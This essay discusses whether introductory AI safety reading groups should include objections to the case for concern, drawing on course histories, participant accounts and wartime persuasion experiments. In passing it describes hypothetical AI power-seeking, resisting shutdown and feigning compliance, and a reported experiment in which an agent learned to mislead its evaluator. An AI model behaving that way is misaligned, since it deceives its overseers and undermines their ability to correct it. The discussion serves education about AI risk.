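# Including objections and counterarguments in introductory AI safety reading groups

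## What introductory AI safety reading groups are and how the question arose

In an introductory AI safety reading group, a small group of newcomers spends several weeks reading set texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and discussing them with a facilitator. Organisers often call it a fellowship, though it works much more like a seminar. Most groups meet at universities or on video calls. The texts first present the case for concern, which is the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work to prevent it. They then cover what researchers and governments might do.

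Many informed people reject that argument, or large parts of it. An organiser has to decide how much time to give these objections in a course that lasts only roughly twelve to twenty-five hours, including reading. Organisers disagree about the right share.

### The format

*AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, is a fairly typical introductory reading group. It meets for two hours a week over eight weeks, in small sections each led by an experienced teaching assistant. Participants get free food, have no work between meetings and need no background in AI. Participants in the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST), should already know the basics of machine learning, such as how a neural network learns from data. They include undergraduates, graduate students and some postdocs.

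Some groups have participants read at home, and others set aside time to read during the session. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which pools the views of organisers from 13 student groups, records a vote of nine to two for reading during the session, because many people skim or skip what they take home. A large share of groups, perhaps most, still set the reading as homework. In a group that reads during the session, adding a text that presents a critic's objections means dropping another text or shortening the discussion.

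Facilitators vary widely in what they know. Of the 28 who led groups in one large online course in 2021, the organisers roughly classed 11 as having a computer science undergraduate's knowledge of machine learning and only four as having a doctorate in the subject or working in it professionally. Their training was a one-hour workshop. At Harvard and MIT the following year, nearly all facilitators had done AI safety research and most were PhD students, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Few campuses can find facilitators with that much experience. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* describes a founder as having to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. The founder may well be the one who has to answer a strong objection in week two.

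Most organisers hope that some participants will later work in the field. AI Safety UCI (2026), the group at the University of California, Irvine, presents its programme as a first step towards a career in technical AI safety research. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles in a year, and its main advice to other groups is to look for talent among the fellows and spend organisers' time on the best of them. Most fellows do not get that far. Georgia Tech's organisers estimated, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, although over 90% of their organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship.

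Some groups also state an educational aim. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants participants to develop their own views about the risks rather than defer to other people's. Deference here means holding a belief because trusted people hold it, without being able to reconstruct the argument. A course can serve both aims, but the reasons for including critics differ between them, and a syllabus may serve one aim well and the other badly.

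### AGI Safety Fundamentals and its descendants

The format goes back to a discussion group in Cambridge, England, that met in 2020 to talk about a paper or blog post on AI safety. Newcomers lacked the background to follow the discussion and didn't come back, and the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, offered to put together a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it), organised a course around it.

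The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups elsewhere took part, in two groups of five. Ngo facilitated one group and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger facilitated the other. The organisers wanted to test the curriculum and train these leaders to facilitate later rounds. Ngo then revised the reading list, and EA Cambridge opened the summer round to anyone online. Its organiser expected about 50 applications and got more than 250; 168 people took part.

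By its early 2022 round, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course had settled into a format that later groups copied. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Participants joined groups of four to six with similar prior knowledge. Each week they read for a couple of hours and met their facilitator for an hour and a half. The course began with an optional introduction to machine learning, followed by seven weeks of discussion and then a project. The first half covered the arguments for concern, and the second half covered technical proposals for making AI safe, with a final week on governance. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* describes the purpose as a high-level understanding of "the AI alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and of the main research directions that aim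 to solve it. That is a reasonable thing for a course to teach, but it treats the existence of the problem as more or less settled.

*AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) notes that BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course's successors, spun out of EA Cambridge. The entry point in 2026 is BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks. Each unit combines three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour video discussion among about eight people. BlueDot promises an AI safety expert as facilitator for every group and says it has trained over 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. It addresses the course to people who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan, so many applicants have presumably accepted much of the case for concern before the first week.

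Student groups adopted the format at the same time. *AI Safety University Organizing* counts about 70 groups, up from nearly zero a few years earlier, and reports that most of the organisers it covers regarded BlueDot's reading lists as a strong base for their own. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, tells student societies that they can use the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and market the course under their own name. TAISI (2025), a Toronto group, describes its curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. New groups can also get help from organisations such as Kairos, which has supported organisers at more than 35 universities, and the European network behind ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*.

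A decision about whether to include critics in one central syllabus can spread to dozens of campuses whose organisers never considered it. Organisers disagree about how freely they should depart from that syllabus. When the organisers from the student groups voted on the claim that one shouldn't tweak the standard curriculum too much, they split 6.5 to 6, with one person apparently casting half a vote.

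Participants also drop out. In autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups received over 230 applications for their joint programme and enrolled about 130 people in 13 reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote up the term. Material scheduled for the last weeks, including any by critics, would have reached fewer than half of those who started.

### The case for concern in four premises

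Courses word the case for AI safety work differently, but it rests on four premises. (1) AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work is coming. (2) Such an AI may pursue goals that people did not intend, because developers shape its behaviour through examples and feedback and cannot write its goals in directly. (3) An AI with unintended goals could gain enough power that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. (4) Work done now can lower this risk. If all four premises are true, some people should be doing that work.

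MIT AI Alignment's *Week 4* introduces two ideas that much of the middle of the argument depends on. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high capability does not guarantee good values. It supports premise 2 by countering the objection that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and do it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. It links premise 2 to premise 3 by explaining why an AI with an odd but harmless-sounding goal might still seek power. Neither idea shows that very capable AI will arrive or that the training methods developers actually use will produce bad goals, and much of the disagreement is about those two claims.

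The conclusion needs every premise, so an objector only has to refute one. But a good objection that only weakens a premise can lower a participant's confidence a lot without changing what they think people should do. Suppose a participant sees a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then has unintended goals, and a 50% chance that it then gains decisive power. The combined chance is one in eight, which many people would still find alarming.

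The premises also describe only one route to disaster. The same week of the MIT course covers AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and the concentration of power. The harm in these cases may come from people using an AI that does exactly what they tell it to, so an objection to premise 2 does not apply to these dangers.

### Kinds of objection and ways of presenting them

In this report, an objection is any argument against a premise or the conclusion of the case for concern. Lumping all objections together causes confusion, because the people who make them often disagree with each other as much as with the organisers.

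Sceptics deny that the danger is real or near. They might argue, for example, that current methods will stall long before they produce anything that could outdo people at most work, so premise 1 is false. Optimists accept that very capable AI is coming but argue that it will probably turn out well, for instance because training on human feedback already gives systems roughly the goals people intend, which goes against premise 2. Critics of the field object to the people and institutions that make the case, and to what they choose to work on. The Cambridge organisers met one such objection early on, when critics warned that a course about AGI might inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. If they are right, premise 4 is doubtful, at least for this kind of work, even if the other three are true.

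One person can hold more than one of these views, but an organiser who assigns only one sceptic still leaves out most of the disagreement.

After choosing an objection, the organiser must decide how to present it. For example, the claim that an advanced AI would resist being switched off can be presented in three ways. A one-sided presentation explains only why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. A two-sided presentation with refutation adds the objection that an AI trained to accept correction would have no such motive, and then a reply, perhaps that training may teach the system to appear compliant. A two-sided presentation without refutation includes the claim and the objection but leaves participants to weigh them.

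The reading list alone doesn't determine which of these a group gets. Lens Academy, another provider of online courses, built an introductory course around one book that argues for concern, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its founder, commenting on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, calls the book imperfect but a relatively compelling introduction to the risk of AI takeover. Even a course like this can include objections, because a book can state them in order to answer them, and a facilitator or participant can raise others in discussion.

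### How participants raised the question

An early version of the complaint concerned a single premise, that AGI would have large-scale goals. When Ngo published a revised outline of the syllabus in late 2021, a participant from the first round noticed that a text asking whether people will build goal-directed AI at all had moved from the required readings to the optional ones. The required texts for that week now took the premise for granted. Before the course, this participant had assumed that any AI trained on an objective must pursue goals in the world, and had learned only from one of the readings that this was open to dispute. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question but said a satisfactory text was hard to find. He settled on part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which examines the premise carefully but itself argues for concern.

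The broader request came in public in May 2023. Clifford (2023), in *Thread*, invited people who had taken the course to post their reflections on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Five participants, including Clifford, did. All five got something out of the course, whether vocabulary, an overview of the field or a reason to do the reading. Two wanted more of the opposing arguments. A participant posting as michel wrote, "Wish it had more counter-arguments to classic AI risk." Sarah Cheng had hoped for more time on arguments for and against AI being an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). She found little of that and said the course hadn't changed her mind much as a result.

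The views of two out of five people on a forum thread are weak evidence of what participants in general want. These people were also already close to effective altruism, where AI risk is a familiar topic, and a complete newcomer might have asked for something else. I think Cheng's comment is the more interesting of the two for an organiser, because it goes against the usual worry that objections will put people off.

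 The missing arguments had left her roughly where she started.

The same comment by michel added that a Stanford group had apparently changed the curriculum to include more counterarguments. He phrased this as a question and gave no source, and nobody in the thread confirmed it, so the claim is hearsay and too weak to cite as a precedent.

Unconvinced participants can also lead an organiser in the opposite direction. In a comment on the Harvard and MIT update, an organiser who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California wrote that a sizeable share of its members still didn't accept that AGI poses an existential risk this century. The group had been mixing Ngo's readings with a more technical course based on coding and machine-learning papers. The organiser planned to shift the mix slightly towards conceptual discussion of AGI and existential risk, where the arguments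 in Ngo's curriculum were stronger.

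## Deciding whether to include objections: the reasons on each side

The organiser at the University of Southern California had members who doubted the case for concern, and planned to give them more arguments for it. Another organiser might have assigned a critic's work so that members could test their doubts. Organisers give plausible reasons for both choices, but most of those reasons support a narrower conclusion than "include objections" or "leave them out".

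### Informed choice

People who accept the case for concern sometimes change their degree or turn down a job because of it, so they ought to know what they are accepting. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, calls it almost uncontroversial that educators have some moral responsibility to help students towards beliefs that are true, well supported and formed by ethical methods. A group that leaves out a serious objection, hoping participants will commit themselves before they come across it, is not using an ethical method, even if its conclusion is true.

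Leaving out objections is reasonable for a group that openly recruits people who have already made up their minds. Participants are adults who chose to come, they can easily find critics online, and clubs aren't normally expected to present the case against their own activity. These reasons are weaker for a course advertised as an introduction to a question, because participants will reasonably assume that the reading list is a fair sample and won't look for other views. They also can't search for a dispute they don't know exists. The early AGI Safety Fundamentals participant who took goal-directed AI for granted learned that it was disputed only from one of the readings.

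One rule of thumb for people who run student groups is to avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Suppose a participant learns, a year after changing career, that the organisers left a strong objection off the reading list because it might put recruits off. Most people would feel used. Hardly anyone would mind if the organisers had dropped a minor objection for lack of time. So the argument from informed choice supports including objections that could change what a participant decides to do. It doesn't support including the others, and it doesn't determine how long to spend on any of them.

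### Convincing people only if the claim is true

A more ambitious argument for organisers comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay about political persuasion by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He divides methods of winning a dispute into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because either side can use it to hurt the other, and rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric too. Reasoned debate is asymmetric, at least under good conditions, because the side that is right can produce better evidence. A movement that relies on symmetric weapons may still win, but being right does not improve its chances.

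Suppose a reading group relies on vivid stories and a charismatic facilitator, and convinces 60% of its participants that AI could cause a catastrophe. Stories and charisma work just as well for a false claim, so the group would have convinced 60% either way. The likelihood ratio is the chance of convincing someone if the claim is true divided by the chance if it is false. Here it is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so learning that a friend came out of the group convinced is no evidence for or against the claim.

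Now suppose a second course also presents good objections to the claim. It convinces 50% of participants if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a ratio of 2.5. An onlooker who initially thinks the claim is 10% likely has odds of 1 to 9. If the onlooker hears that a participant was convinced, they multiply those odds by 2.5 to get 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%. Hearing instead that a participant was not convinced would lower the onlooker's probability from 10% to about 6.5%, since 50% of participants remain unconvinced if the claim is true and 80% if it is false.

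If two convinced participants were independent, they would take the onlooker from 10% to about 41%. But participants in one group share a facilitator and a reading list and spend time together, so fifty of them are much weaker evidence than fifty independent people would be. This matters because people are influenced by how many others hold a view. A newcomer who sees that everyone in the room is worried may defer to them, even though their worry shows only how the course affects people.

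The second course convinces ten fewer people out of every hundred if the claim is true, but it also misleads forty fewer if the claim is false. An organiser who thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true should prefer the second course unless a well-founded recruit does more than four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. An organiser who thinks it is 90% likely should prefer the one-sided course unless a mistaken recruit does more than about twice as much harm as a well-founded one does good. Confident organisers therefore have a coherent reason to leave objections out, but they should ask where their confidence came from. If it came from a course with a ratio of 1, it is poor evidence for the claim.

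Nobody can measure the 20%, because nobody can run the same course in a world where the claim is false. Adding objections also may not make a course more asymmetric. Alexander expects a debate to favour the truth only if both people want to be there, accept that they may be wrong, and stick to one subject, with no audience to impress. A reading group meets some of these conditions, but its members have an audience, and the facilitator has usually heard the arguments before. Alexander also thinks that even good debate changes minds very slowly.

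A method can also favour the wrong side. *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021), a short entry in the wiki of the rationalist forum LessWrong, records a warning about this from the writer Davis Kingsley. It could easily happen in a two-hour session. An objection that takes one sentence to state and an hour to answer helps the objector, and rehearsed answers help the organisers, whoever is right. An organiser who picks an objection because it is easy to refute may well convince more people, but would do so whether or not the claim is true. The argument from truth-tracking therefore only supports including objections that have some chance of winning.

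### Who stays and who leaves

A course also affects who joins the group afterwards. A student who had kept away from one university's effective altruism group illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice has talked to communists, crypto enthusiasts and many other people with strange ideas. She expects such people to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, so she suspends judgement. At the opening session she disputes some of the assumptions, and she is unimpressed when the facilitators thank her for raising her concerns and then build on those assumptions anyway. Bob arrives at university unsure what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. The arguments amaze him, and he wouldn't know how to check them.

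Bob comes back and Alice doesn't. If organisers judge themselves by the number of committed members, they will count Bob as a success and never find out what they lost when Alice left, because people who leave rarely explain why. Bob may then help run next year's group. Over several years the membership fills up with people who find the opening session convincing.

The model has some basis in experience. A friend of the same student attended an introductory effective altruism course, offered criticism when the organisers invited it, got no satisfying reply and then watched them build on the claims he had questioned. But a commenter pointed out that one could just as easily invent Cindy, an independent-minded sceptic who is attracted to the group, and Dennis, an aimless believer who leaves for another society. Nobody has counted how many people are like Alice and how many are like Cindy.

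There is a bit more evidence from AI safety itself. A Finnish data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, came out unconvinced and wrote a long account of why. Ngo, who designed the course, replied that his default guess was that she was applying an unusually high level of rigour, and that it seemed valuable for her to keep applying it to the topic. He may have been being kind, but he did allow that his course could fail to convince someone because she was rigorous.

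For AI safety, the decision depends largely on how much a few careful people matter compared with many committed ones. The student who came up with Alice and Bob granted that one full-time safety researcher may be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who only think the subject is important, which seems to favour Bob. But the student argued that most of the impact comes from a small number of researchers, all of whom reason unusually well, so a group that gives up careful people to attract more people may lose its most valuable members and gain its least valuable. This is plausible but unproven. Georgia Tech's organisers found that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, so they should at least care which fellows those are.

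Alice left because nobody answered an objection she raised, not because the reading list lacked a critic. A group that assigned a critic's essay and then ignored it for the rest of the term would also lose her. The selection argument is therefore a reason to take objections seriously when they come up. Assigning some in advance helps mainly because it gives facilitators time to prepare.

### Whether later research improves

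The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has argued that incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs, which lead to useless solutions. For example, a researcher who can't explain why an AI system would deceive anyone will struggle to tell a useful deception detector from a useless one.

Many people in the field seem to be in roughly this position. One person spoke one-to-one with about 75 fellows in five research fellowships, programmes of around 8 to 12 weeks in which people carry out a project, usually under a mentor. Many of the fellows seemed unable to show that they understood the argument, for example by walking someone through one route to catastrophe in detail or predicting what a leading researcher would think about a new question. The programmes give them little reason to learn, because they have a paper to finish, the mentor already has a research agenda, and admitting doubts about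 the whole enterprise in front of other fellows is embarrassing. The estimate is an impression based on a sample that leans towards people working on governance, and its author admitted to partly describing themselves.

Discussing objections matters more in AI safety than it would in a mature science. A chemist can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry is important, because chemists have already worked out which questions are worth asking. AI safety researchers haven't, so one who defers to others on the basic questions may be relying on a guess.

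On the other side, telling people to work everything out for themselves can be harmful. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls being told as he entered the field that he needed an "inside view", meaning beliefs he had formed himself rather than adopted from smarter people. He found the pressure so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. Researchers may also develop their understanding by doing research, in which case newcomers don't need it at the start.

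Objections test understanding well because participants have to work out which premise each one threatens. But participants could get much the same benefit by writing out the case for concern from memory. Where they get stuck, they learn what they have been taking on trust. So concern for research quality is a reason to have participants rebuild the argument, and reading critics is only one way to do that.

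### The hours available

A week of objections takes up two of the sixteen hours in a typical eight-week course, and something else has to go.

Some people think the standard course already leaves out too much of the case for concern. A commenter on LessWrong listed topics that AI Safety Fundamentals seemed to be missing, including an intuition for how far machines could surpass human intelligence, the surprising results that powerful optimisation can produce, the size of the future at stake, and how badly societies sometimes respond to new problems. The list also included the complexity of human values, which means that an AI that follows someone's everyday wishes could still be far from one they would trust to act on its own. The commenter had only skimmed the curriculum again and expected to be wrong about some of the items.

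This complaint is compatible with the request for more counterarguments, because a course can easily leave out both the best arguments for high risk and the best arguments against it. Participants then spend sixteen hours on a mediocre version of the case. Adding critics to such a course could make things worse, because participants would see a weak argument refuted and conclude that no strong one exists.

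Limited time is a good reason not to give objections a large share of the course, but it doesn't justify leaving them out entirely, because the same argument would rule out every text on the list. Objections can also improve understanding without adding much time. For example, participants will better understand the claim that societies respond badly to new dangers if they also consider the reply that governments and companies act once a danger becomes obvious.

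### Newcomers who already know the sceptical view

According to this argument, people hear all their lives that killer robots belong in films, so a few weeks of the other side only balances what they have already heard. The Finnish data scientist's history fits this well. At university she learned that AI was statistics and programming, with nothing magical about it, and her professors stressed bias in data, military use, surveillance and job losses. When she came across warnings about AI destroying humanity, they mainly amused her. She had known the sceptical view for years before anyone in effective altruism tried to talk her out of it.

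But she had mostly absorbed an attitude, and her reading did change parts of it. A popular online course from her own university teaches that a superintelligent machine asked to make paper clips would be intelligent enough to realise that nobody wanted the whole planet turned into a paper-clip factory. She once half accepted this argument but later learned to explain why it fails. A machine might understand what people meant and still have no reason to care. Her remaining doubts were more technical. She wanted to know where a hypothetical system's training data would come from, how accurate the system would have to be, and which limits of present systems its designers had assumed away. She had learned little about these questions from ordinary life or the course. She had asked for a discussion group with at least one other person from industry but didn't get one.

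So the argument counts only against spending time on objections that everyone has already heard, which a facilitator can collect from the participants in five minutes. Most newcomers have never heard the better objections. The argument also depends on who attends. Concern about AI has become far more mainstream since 2022, and a course like BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* can't assume that its participants arrive as sceptics. Some may never have heard a good argument that the danger is exaggerated.

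### Confusion and inaction

Organisers also worry that participants who hear both sides will end up with no view and do nothing. The data scientist came close to this. She had taken the course, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two of the three books she said people usually recommend on the subject, and followed many of the links friends sent her, but she still had no coherent opinion. She also wrote that as long as she didn't know how important AI safety was, she wouldn't let herself care about it, only about estimating its importance.

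But too many objections didn't cause it. During the course she noticed that, instead of speaking as herself, she had slipped into what she called an "AI safety compatible" mode. She used the right slang, made relaxed assumptions about what future systems could do and talked about the problem as something "we" should work on. After each meeting she was relieved that nobody had noticed. She could take part in discussions this way, but she kept her real doubts out of them, so nothing anyone said could change her underlying view. When she raised a doubt with friends, they often sent a link. If she had already read it, they tended to give up and tell her that it was fine to disagree.

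She also had reasons to avoid a conclusion. If AI risk was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, the movement she had given years to had made an enormous mistake. She was afraid her friends would think less of her, and felt better when she asked them and they said they wouldn't.

One person's account can't show how often this happens, and she had far more technical experience than most participants. But it does suggest that hiding objections is a poor way to reduce confusion, at least for people who arrive with objections of their own. Nanda had a different difficulty, which was that he felt he had to settle the question before he could do anything. An organiser can help with that by telling participants that they don't have to. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in eight can be very uncertain and still have good reason to work on the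 problem. Participants probably do act somewhat less when questions are left open. Much of that reluctance comes from believing they must be sure first, and a facilitator can challenge that belief directly.

### Urgency

If dangerous AI is a few years away, spending a term on doubts about it may look like a waste of time. An example in Tillson's *When to Teach for Belief* (2017), which is about schools, shows why this feels so compelling. In the example, only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns it from his doctor along with his diagnosis and complains that nobody told him. "You never asked," the doctor replies. The doctor has obviously done wrong, because people who know about a grave danger have a duty to volunteer the information.

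An organiser who skips the objections because time is short is assuming that very capable AI is coming soon and will be dangerous, which many of the objections deny. The appeal to urgency can't persuade a participant who doubts those premises. It matters more for the organiser's own choice between a one-sided and a two-sided course, because urgency raises the value of each recruit whose views are well founded. But it doesn't show that the recruits' views are well founded.

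Urgency also makes mistakes more serious, because someone who has five useful years and spends two of them on a pointless project can't get them back. The person who talked to the 75 fellows expects the pressure to grow as powerful AI gets closer, and urgency to crowd out curiosity just when people in the field most need to be able to change their minds. Two hours of objections in an eight-week course won't delay anyone's career, though urgency is a reason to choose the objections carefully and keep them short.

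### False balance and what to teach as open

The most principled worry about including objections is false balance. If the evidence strongly favours one view, giving opposing views equal time misleads people about the state of knowledge. No decent biology course, for example, spends half the term on creationism. An organiser who thinks the case for concern about AI is about as solid as the case for evolution will see a week of critics' readings as false balance too.

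Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when a teacher should present a question as open. Under the epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981, a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. This is a better test than whether people disagree, since some people deny the Holocaust. Michael Hand has defended the criterion since 2008, including in *Revisited* (2026). If one answer is known to be true, the teacher should aim for students to believe it, which Hand calls directive teaching. If the question is open, the teacher should aim for understanding and let students make up their own minds.

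Hand worried that a teacher who tries to produce a belief without decisive evidence must be relying on something other than evidence, which would be indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, because a person can reasonably believe something that other people reasonably deny, and a teacher could pass on the honest grounds for it. So an organiser who argues for AI risk isn't indoctrinating anyone merely because the question is unsettled. But Tillson reaches a similar rule for a different reason. When it matters a great deal whether people believe the right thing, teachers risk serious harm by treating an open question as settled or a settled question as open. In those cases, he thinks teachers should try to produce a belief only when there is a consensus on it among experts.

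The demand for consensus answers an argument that organisers sometimes find tempting. Darwin was right about natural selection while experts were still fighting over it, and perhaps safety researchers are right about AI in the same way. Perhaps they are. But most teachers aren't experts and can only pass on authority that they have borrowed from people who are. A schoolteacher in 1860 had no means of knowing that Darwin's side would win. A student facilitator with an hour's training is in much the same position. (Hand and Tillson were writing about children, who can't leave. Adults can, which makes a looser standard defensible, though adults can also change careers on the strength of what they hear.)

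Experts disagree about the case for concern as a whole. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, and a facilitator who quotes the share of researchers who take the danger seriously should also mention that range. But some of the four premises are more settled than others, and each contains something a facilitator can teach as true.

Premise 1 is that AI able to match people at most intellectual work is coming. Even people who take the danger seriously have disagreed about how it will arrive. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, would not achieve this without further breakthroughs, while other safety researchers expected that it would. A facilitator should correct factual mistakes about what AI systems can already do, but when they will match people at most intellectual work is an open question. What AI can do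 changes fast, so an organiser should check each term whether a sceptical text still describes current systems.

Premise 2 says that an AI may pursue goals nobody intended. The data scientist's complaints led to a good example of how to separate what experiments have shown about this from what is still unknown. She objected that the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus described an AI as "deceiving" its developers when, in her view, people had simply judged its behaviour badly. Ngo rewrote the passage to say that an agent in a 2017 experiment had learned behaviour that misled its human evaluator, but that deliberate deception was probably beyond the agents of the time. A facilitator can teach the misleading behaviour as an experimental result, while whether training will give far more capable systems harmful goals is still open.

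Premise 3 says that such an AI could gain enough power to escape correction. A facilitator can safely teach that if a system can plan and has long-term goals, power would help it reach most of them. But claiming that every advanced AI will therefore seek power goes too far, since researchers dispute whether training produces systems that single-mindedly pursue anything.

Premise 4 is that work done now can lower the risk, and safety researchers disagree about it. Russell favours assistance games, in which an AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it from how they behave. In 2022 Ngo thought this approach accounted for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work needed to solve the alignment problem. Another researcher in the same discussion thought there was about a 50% chance that one well-known objection would defeat the approach, but that it would obviously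 be worth pursuing if there were no other objections. Some people doubt premise 4 because they are more pessimistic than the organisers. The data scientist wanted to know why anyone believed safe AI was possible.

Including objections doesn't require giving them equal time. When the evidence on an open question favors one side, a course can spend more time on that side. It should refute objections that rest on a mistake, such as the claim that a clever enough machine would automatically want what people want, but present without a verdict those that a well-informed person can still reasonably hold. This avoids both false balance and the false certainty that a one-sided course risks when it treats an open premise as settled.

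Organisers can't easily hide what they think, since most of them started the group because they were worried. Warnick and Smith, two critics of the epistemic criterion, propose "soft-directive teaching", in which the teacher states a position, gives the reasons for it, and adds something like "you should also think carefully about why we might be wrong". This suits a reading group better than pretending to be neutral. Tillson has a reservation that organisers should take seriously. He thinks that teaching centred on sustained advocacy works as teaching for belief, whatever the teacher intends, and he is suspicious of the word "we", which can quietly include the students. A facilitator may sincerely invite disagreement in week one, but if the next seven weeks are about how to solve the problem, participants will have a good idea what answer the group expects.

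## What experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages found

Organisers who leave out objections often do so for fear of weakening conviction. Since 1945, psychologists have tested whether mentioning the other side makes a message less persuasive, mostly using broadcasts, speeches and advertisements. On average, mentioning the other side makes very little difference, and answering its arguments is slightly more persuasive than ignoring them. But these experiments measured only persuasion, and the two most famous ones persuaded people of things that turned out to be false.

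### Soldiers and the length of the Pacific war

Early in 1945 the US Army thought its soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end, so it ordered programmes to show them how much fighting remained. The people who made such programmes often disagreed about whether to include opposing arguments. Some wanted to leave them out because they might raise doubts that listeners didn't already have. Others expected men who disagreed with the Army's view to rehearse their own arguments while listening and to resent hearing nothing about them. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists doing research for the War Department, tested who was right. They published the study in 1949, and Schramm (1960) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

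In each of two radio programmes, a commentator concluded that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme ran for fifteen minutes and covered the distances involved, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that the Americans had not yet fought, and the determination of its people. The two-sided programme added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses, wherever they were relevant. The commentator argued that the war would be long even allowing for these advantages, so the programme was closer to answering the objections than to leaving them open. It didn't give the sides equal time or present the strongest case for a short war. The same share of an eight-week course would be more than a week and a half.

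The researchers picked three platoons at random from each of eight training companies. Two each heard a different programme, and the third heard neither. The men filled in an anonymous survey beforehand and another straight after the programme, each with a cover story so that nobody would suspect an experiment. Of the 625 men in the final sample, 214 heard each programme and 197 heard neither. To measure each programme's effect, the researchers took the percentage of men who moved to a longer estimate and subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter one. They then subtracted the same difference for the men who had heard neither programme.

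The two programmes were equally effective overall. But the two-sided one worked better on men who had expected a short war (48% against 36%) and worse on men who had expected a long one (23% against 52%). It also worked better on high school graduates (49% against 35%) and worse on men who had not graduated (31% against 46%). The net percentages for each combination of prior opinion and education are as follows.

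| Prior opinion and education | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war, not a high school graduate | 44% | 51% |
| Expected a short war, high school graduate | 30% | 44% |
| Expected a long war, not a high school graduate | 64% | −3% |
| Expected a long war, high school graduate | 39% | 54% |

The two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups. The exception was the men who hadn't finished high school and already expected a long war, and the usual summary of this study, that objections backfire on people who already agree, is based entirely on them. Probably fewer than thirty of these men heard each programme, since only about a quarter of the sample expected a long war and about half hadn't finished high school. The gap is still too large to put down to chance, and the researchers suggested that these men may not have met the opposing arguments before. University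 students are more like the high school graduates, and among graduates who already agreed, the objections seem to have strengthened their agreement. The researchers warned that figures for such small groups are unstable.

The study also found, by accident, that men who heard the two-sided programme were more likely to notice a missing argument. Neither programme mentioned possible help from the Soviet Union, because the Army couldn't take a position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the programmes, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When the researchers asked what was missing, 23% of those who heard the two-sided programme named Russian help, against 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. Among optimists who were counting on a great deal of Russian help, 37% of those who heard the two-sided programme thought it did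 a good job of giving the facts, against 53% of those who heard the one-sided programme.

The researchers concluded that listeners expect more from a presentation that seems to cover both sides, so it can "boomerang" if it omits an argument they know. A course with a week called "Criticisms of AI safety" could look less honest than an openly one-sided course if it skips the objection half the group arrived with. Including the other objections still helped, though. Even among the men counting on Russia, the two-sided programme moved 43% to a longer estimate, compared with 36% for the one-sided programme. Among the other optimists, the figures were 52% and 36%.

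The two-sided programme was better than the one-sided one at changing the minds of listeners who expected the war to end soon, but those listeners turned out to be right. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe.

### When listeners later hear the other side

The soldiers gave their opinions within minutes, before anyone could argue with them. Participants in a reading group will later meet critics, so an organiser also needs to know how well their convictions hold up under criticism.

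Lumsdaine and another psychologist, Irving Janis, tested this in early 1949 and published the results in 1953. Cohen (1964) describes the design in *The Communication*. Listeners heard either a one-sided or a two-sided programme arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a reply that elaborated on the objections in the two-sided programme and added some new ones. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

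The two programmes did equally well among listeners who heard no reply. Hearing the reply removed almost all of the one-sided programme's effect. Lumsdaine and Janis reported that, among listeners who heard it, a net 61% of the two-sided programme's audience had still moved towards the programme's conclusion, compared with 2% of the one-sided programme's audience.

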